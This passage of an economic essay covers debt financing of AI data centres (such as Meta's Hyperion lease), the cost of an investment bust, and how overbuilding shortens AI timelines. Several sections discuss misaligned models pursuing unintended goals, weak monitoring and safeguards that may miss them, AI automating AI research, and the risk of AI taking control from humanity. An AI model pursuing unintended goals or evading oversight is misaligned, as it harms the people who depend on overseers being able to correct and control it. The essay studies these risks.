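Until 2025 the big companies paid for data centres mostly out of their profits. Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. Fitzgerald calculates that free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion at the four largest spenders. Amazon's was −$42 billion.

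Morgan Stanley expects the AI build-out to need about $2.9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2028, more than half of it from outside the big companies. It expects about 60 percent of the total to be equity and 40 percent debt, with most of the debt coming from *private credit*, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks or the bond market. That debt share falls between those of the British and American railways. Bonds made up 23 percent of the money in British railways in 1850 and more than three quarters of what American railroads raised before 1873.

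Some buildings carry much more debt than the average suggests. The big companies tend to buy the computers with their own money and leave the buildings to outside investors, who typically borrow 70 to 80 percent of the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Hyperion, a two-gigawatt Meta data centre in Louisiana. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion it needed. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on five four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any lease, but if the site then sells for less than a guaranteed price, Meta has to make up the difference.

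Meta is certain to owe either the later rents or the guarantee, but it records neither as debt. To keep them off its books, it pays at least one percentage point more in interest than it would on its own bonds, or more than $5 billion over the life of the loan. The industry's big companies have promised about $970 billion in lease payments, $660 billion of which is not on their balance sheets.

Like Samuel Insull's holding companies, Hyperion has very little equity and a lot of debt. When Insull's top companies failed, nobody else was liable for their debts, whereas Hyperion's lenders can collect from Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world. But many guarantees like this could come due at once, because a fall in demand for AI that emptied the data centers would also hurt the companies that guaranteed the debt. Lenders to smaller builders have no guarantee as strong as Meta's.

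### What a debt-financed bust costs

The economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied housing and share-price bubbles in 17 countries over about 140 years. They found that the recession after a bubble was deeper and the recovery slower when lending had also boomed. Housing bubbles financed by borrowing did the most harm, while share bubbles without a lending boom did much less. The British cases fit this pattern. Shareholders had mostly financed the boom of the 1840s, and its collapse did less damage to lenders than the crisis of 1866.

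The telecommunications bust fits this pattern less well. The industry owed about $1 trillion when it crashed, yet the American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months, probably in part because bondholders and shareholders, rather than banks, took most of the losses. Private credit may work in the same way. Investors in these funds usually can't withdraw their money at short notice, so a run like the one on Jay Cooke's bank is less likely. But banks lend to the funds, and to some data centres directly, and Van Nieuwerburgh worries most that nobody can see who would bear the losses.

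Even without a financial crisis, an end to the build-out would hurt the economy. Telecommunications companies cut their spending by 60 percent between 2000 and 2002, which took away about 0.7 percent of GDP. The same percentage cut from the $755 billion of spending in 2026 would take away 1.4 percent of GDP, or about 1 percent counting only the American part, and some of that loss would fall on foreign chipmakers. A 60 percent cut from the 2027 estimate would take away 2 percent.

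If a bust held American output 1 percent below normal for two years, AI would take four years to make up the loss. This assumes the net gain of 0.5 percent of GDP a year in the first row of the social saving table. AI as a whole could do that, as the railroads did. But as with the surplus railroad lines, the loss has to be counted against the extra data centres, which were already losing money on the figures above.

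## What overbuilding does to the time available for AI safety

The social saving, growth accounting and market access all measure how much cheaper or larger output became, but none of them accounts for a catastrophe that the technology might cause. This gap was smaller for railways, because the omitted harms, such as the slump after 1873, had already happened and historians could debate their size. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could kill most people or take control from humanity. Nothing like that has happened, so no prices, censuses or company accounts reflect it, and the worst outcome would leave nobody to estimate the harm.

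In principle this risk is a spillover, so it should be subtracted from the social return. A boom that brought railways forward gave people the benefits sooner, at the cost of some interest, but a boom that brings AI forward also shortens *AI timelines*, the estimated time until AI reaches some level of capability, here a dangerous one. Researchers and governments then have less time to learn how to control such systems. How much less depends on how strongly investment affects compute, how strongly compute affects capability, and how soon greater capability becomes dangerous.

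### From money to compute

Training a leading model costs about $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers have been increasing training compute about fivefold a year. If revenue falls short of expectations, companies may cut their spending sharply, which would substantially slow the growth in training compute.

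There was no sign of this by late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Total AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year, so the leading developers are probably taking a larger share of it, which they can't do forever.

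A fall in investment would take time to affect AI developers. Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that larger projects take longer to build, but that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses.

Overbuilding may affect research more than it affects customers. Surplus computing capacity tends to be cheap, and a developer can use it for research without finding any customers. The surplus could therefore add little to economic output and still lead to dangerous AI systems sooner.

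### From compute to capability

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of software task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. They assumed that time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that efficiency improves as developers spend more compute on experiments. After a short adjustment period, this gives:

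growth in time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

Here, s is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, λ (lambda) is how strongly research responds to compute for experiments, and β (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon, so time horizon doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

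To check whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes by nearly the same methods. A single value of s explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, or 95 percent after an adjustment for the amount of training data. The value was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives 2.8 times the time horizon. They don't consider this result decisive, because they tested only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

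They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks 50 percent of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than it otherwise would.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves after three years, a milestone eight doublings away takes 76 months instead of 56, and one twelve doublings away takes 132 months instead of 84. The delays are 20 months and 48 months.

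METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), forecasts a milder slowdown, in which limits on compute slow progress "somewhat" and more work on algorithms makes up part of the difference. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this offset by treating compute as the only input to research. When they added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 percent.

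### When AI does the research

A bigger problem is that the forecast assumes AI systems can't speed up AI research by doing the work themselves. By late 2026 they seemed to be doing so. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study also found that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up.

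Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But an April 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* also points to a faster pace. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

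If AI systems do the research, progress depends less on new compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the stretch from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the end of the stretch as at the start, and quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. A stretch that takes a year with compute doubling every six months would take about 17 months if compute stopped growing at the start, and about two years if compute fell by half and stayed there. A crash at that point would therefore delay the end of the stretch by months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, by contrast, progress would slow year after year once compute stopped growing.

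The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. A stretch that takes two years with growing compute would take more than four without that growth. Progress might also stall for other reasons. An Epoch report from July 2026 suggests that it may be hard to divide research into useful parallel work for millions of automated researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that AI systems may be good at raising benchmark scores but worse at major breakthroughs, and that political and social barriers could stop the process.

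### Weak models as the main protection

A capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, because developers can train it to behave well and monitor what it does. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

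The review was fairly lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If it is right, though, the speed of AI progress matters a great deal, because protection that comes from a model's weakness disappears as the model gets stronger, while a good safeguard can keep working. If that protection would have lasted four more years, doubling the pace cuts it to two and halves the time to prepare safeguards.

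METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar position on AI that speeds up AI research. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Warnings may also become less reliable, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

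### How much a crash would lengthen timelines

Some people expect a crash to matter a lot because developers would have less money. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers might no longer be able to pay for new models, even if AI as capable as people were imminent. It also argues that high investment is evidence that such AI is near, so a crash would weaken that evidence. The news site Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* concludes that a crash would probably push back the dates in existing forecasts, almost none of which allow for a fall in investment.

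Others expect a smaller effect. In 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd thought a 50 percent fall in AI share prices might lengthen his own AI timelines by a couple of years. He later added that past investment had locked in much of the growth in compute, so a cut in investment might take a couple of years to have any effect. In *Bubble Politics* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht went further, saying that companies had arguably already funded all the compute they would need to build human-level AI.

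Part of this disagreement is about how long investment would stay low. Suppose developers' compute is quadrupling every year. If a crash halves their compute and growth then resumes at the old rate, they are six months behind. If compute instead only doubles each year for five years after a crash, they are two and a half years behind. A long slump is possible, since the crash of 1873 set the American railroad network back by about half a decade.

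Cheap compute would offset some of the delay. Transformer suggests that rich companies with strong convictions could buy data-centre capacity at "cents on the dollar" and perhaps even speed up their research. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025) expects a surplus because developers can cut training and research at short notice, while data centres built for customers need years of use to pay for themselves. A slump would therefore mostly hurt the data centres' owners. Ellen worries that the remaining researchers would use the cheap compute to invent more efficient kinds of AI, without managers pressing them to release products.

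In 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, wrote that the bubble would most likely pop by 2027. No crash had come by late 2026. The two companies' revenue has grown enormously since 2025, though debt now funds more of the industry's building. Mowshowitz quotes a newer extrapolation by Todd, in which Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that is right, a crash in 2027 would come too late to change much, because companies have already paid for most of the compute that would arrive before then.

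### What a crash would do to safety work

A boom can pay for safety research as well as for more capable models. Todd pointed out that many people who fund AI safety have wealth tied to AI companies, so a crash could halve what they can give. Such charitable money has grown since. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, mentions that Anthropic recently gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which would shrink if the company's value fell. These losses would do less harm than they seem to, because dangerous AI would probably be further away at that point.

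Safety research inside companies grows with the boom, but so does the capability research it has to keep up with. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that a developer uses half of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers. With that split, every extra dollar of compute for safety comes with ten for capability. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would be too damaging.

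More compute could make development safer if companies were willing to wait. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compute quadruples in a year. A developer that waited a year to run the same research programme would need only an eighth of its compute for it, instead of half, and could give the three eighths this frees to safety research or customers. Companies racing each other tend to use the extra compute to develop faster instead.

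Ellen, Leicht and Todd all expect a crash to discredit people who have warned about powerful AI. Leicht says these people earned their reputation by correctly predicting that AI would progress faster than others expected. Politicians might take falling share prices as proof that the prediction was wrong, even though a company can lose money on a technology that keeps improving. He expects populist policies against AI to gain ground and advises safety advocates to keep quiet for a while. Ellen thinks a crash would be the best chance to restrict AI companies, because they would be short of money and the public would be angry. Ellen wants to fund a movement outside the AI safety community to do this.

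Ellen's view has some historical support. The collapse of Samuel Insull's power companies helped bring about the securities laws of the 1930s. But those laws dealt with the financial abuses that had just ruined investors. After an AI crash, lawmakers' obvious targets would be data-centre debt and misleading claims to shareholders, and rules on either would do little about misaligned models. Regulation has also moved ahead without a crash. By October 2026 California had an AI safety law, SB 53, and Anthropic had drafted a federal bill that would override parts of state law.

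### The added risk that cancels the gain

If overbuilding brings AI's benefits forward by three years, and those benefits are worth 3 percent of GDP a year, the gain is 9 percent of one year's GDP, before subtracting the interest on building early. If a catastrophe would cost 50 years of GDP, which is roughly what all future output is worth today at a discount rate of 2 percent, then an added risk of 0.18 percentage points (0.09 ÷ 50), or about 1 in 560, cancels the gain.

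| Gain per year, % of GDP | Years brought forward | Cost of catastrophe, years of GDP | Added risk that cancels the gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 300 | 0.03 |

In the row with a cost of 5 years of GDP, the world recovers from the disaster. The last row accounts for people valuing their lives at more than they consume. If a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, human extinction costs about 300 years of GDP.

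Three percent is a generous estimate for surplus capacity, since the social saving for all of AI in the previous section was 1.5 percent. Three years is also generous, because in Whitfill and colleagues' model a boom that doubles developers' compute brings progress forward only by the time compute takes to double. But a shorter advance reduces both the gain and the added risk, so it changes the comparison less than one might expect.

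Whether the added risk exceeds the threshold depends on how dangerous AI is and how useful extra time would be. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent on the slower schedule, and each lost year raises it by a tenth of its current level. Losing three years then adds about 1.7 percentage points, nine times the threshold in the first row. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, the same loss adds 0.17 points, and the boom's benefits and harms almost balance. If the risk starts at 5 percent but each lost year raises it by only a hundredth of its current level, the boom is again slightly worthwhile. So someone who thinks the risk is a few percent can defend overbuilding only by arguing that extra time would hardly help.

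Even that argument may fail, because extinction three years earlier would also wipe out those three years of output. If the total risk is 3 percent at any speed, the expected loss is 3 percent of three years' GDP, or 9 percent of one year's GDP, which equals the gain from the boom.

### Growth models with a risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones has asked how much risk people should accept for faster growth. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and society can stop using it at any time. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. If each percentage rise in consumption is worth as much as the last, the expected value of using AI for T years is proportional to

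e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.10T)

The first part of the expression is the chance of surviving, and the second is the value of life for the survivors. The expression is largest at T = 40, when survivors are 55 times richer and the chance of having died is 33 percent.

The answer changes completely if extra income loses its value faster. If each doubling of consumption is worth half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. This is because people who are already comfortable gain less from getting richer but still lose just as much by dying. The table above favours speed because it counts every dollar of extra GDP equally.

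Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns how dangerous a technology is while adopting it. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because more is at stake if it turns out to be harmful. Companies that don't bear the full damage adopt the technology too quickly. An investment boom also speeds up adoption, since owners of surplus data centres need customers soon.

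In other models, faster growth could be less dangerous. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one in which growth raises the risk of extinction until people notice the danger and spend more on safety, after which the risk falls. Faster growth could then get the world through the dangerous period sooner. This depends on people reacting in time and coordinating, and the paper warns that an AI whose values were fixed before anyone recognised the danger might keep underestimating it.

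### Lives and rivals

Delaying AI would also lead to more deaths if AI would speed up medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If AI prevented 1 percent of those deaths, having it three years sooner would save about 1.8 million people. An added extinction risk of about 0.02 percentage points would cause as many deaths on average among the 8 billion people alive today. If AI prevented a tenth of all deaths, the equivalent risk would be about 0.2 points, and if it prevented half, about 1.1 points. Jones similarly finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would also let them live longer.

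These thresholds are somewhat too high, because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would also kill children and prevent later generations from existing. They also rest on the assumption that every life saved by having AI earlier is due to the surplus data centres. But they show that someone who expects enormous medical progress and sees little danger can reasonably oppose delay.

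The other main reply is that a company or country that slows down lets a less careful one lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. He wants to start a "race to the top", in which one company shows it can build AI responsibly and others have to follow, and he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. If every developer reasons this way, though, they all go faster and none gains a lead.

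A smaller boom avoids part of this problem because it would slow all the developers who depend on the same investors at once, but it wouldn't slow China's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. If that gap held for the two countries as a whole, and compute quadrupled each year, the American lead would be nearly two years. American developers would then still be ahead after a six-month delay, but not after a three-year one. This comparison is crude because it rests on two sites, and Chinese developers can learn from American research without matching American compute.
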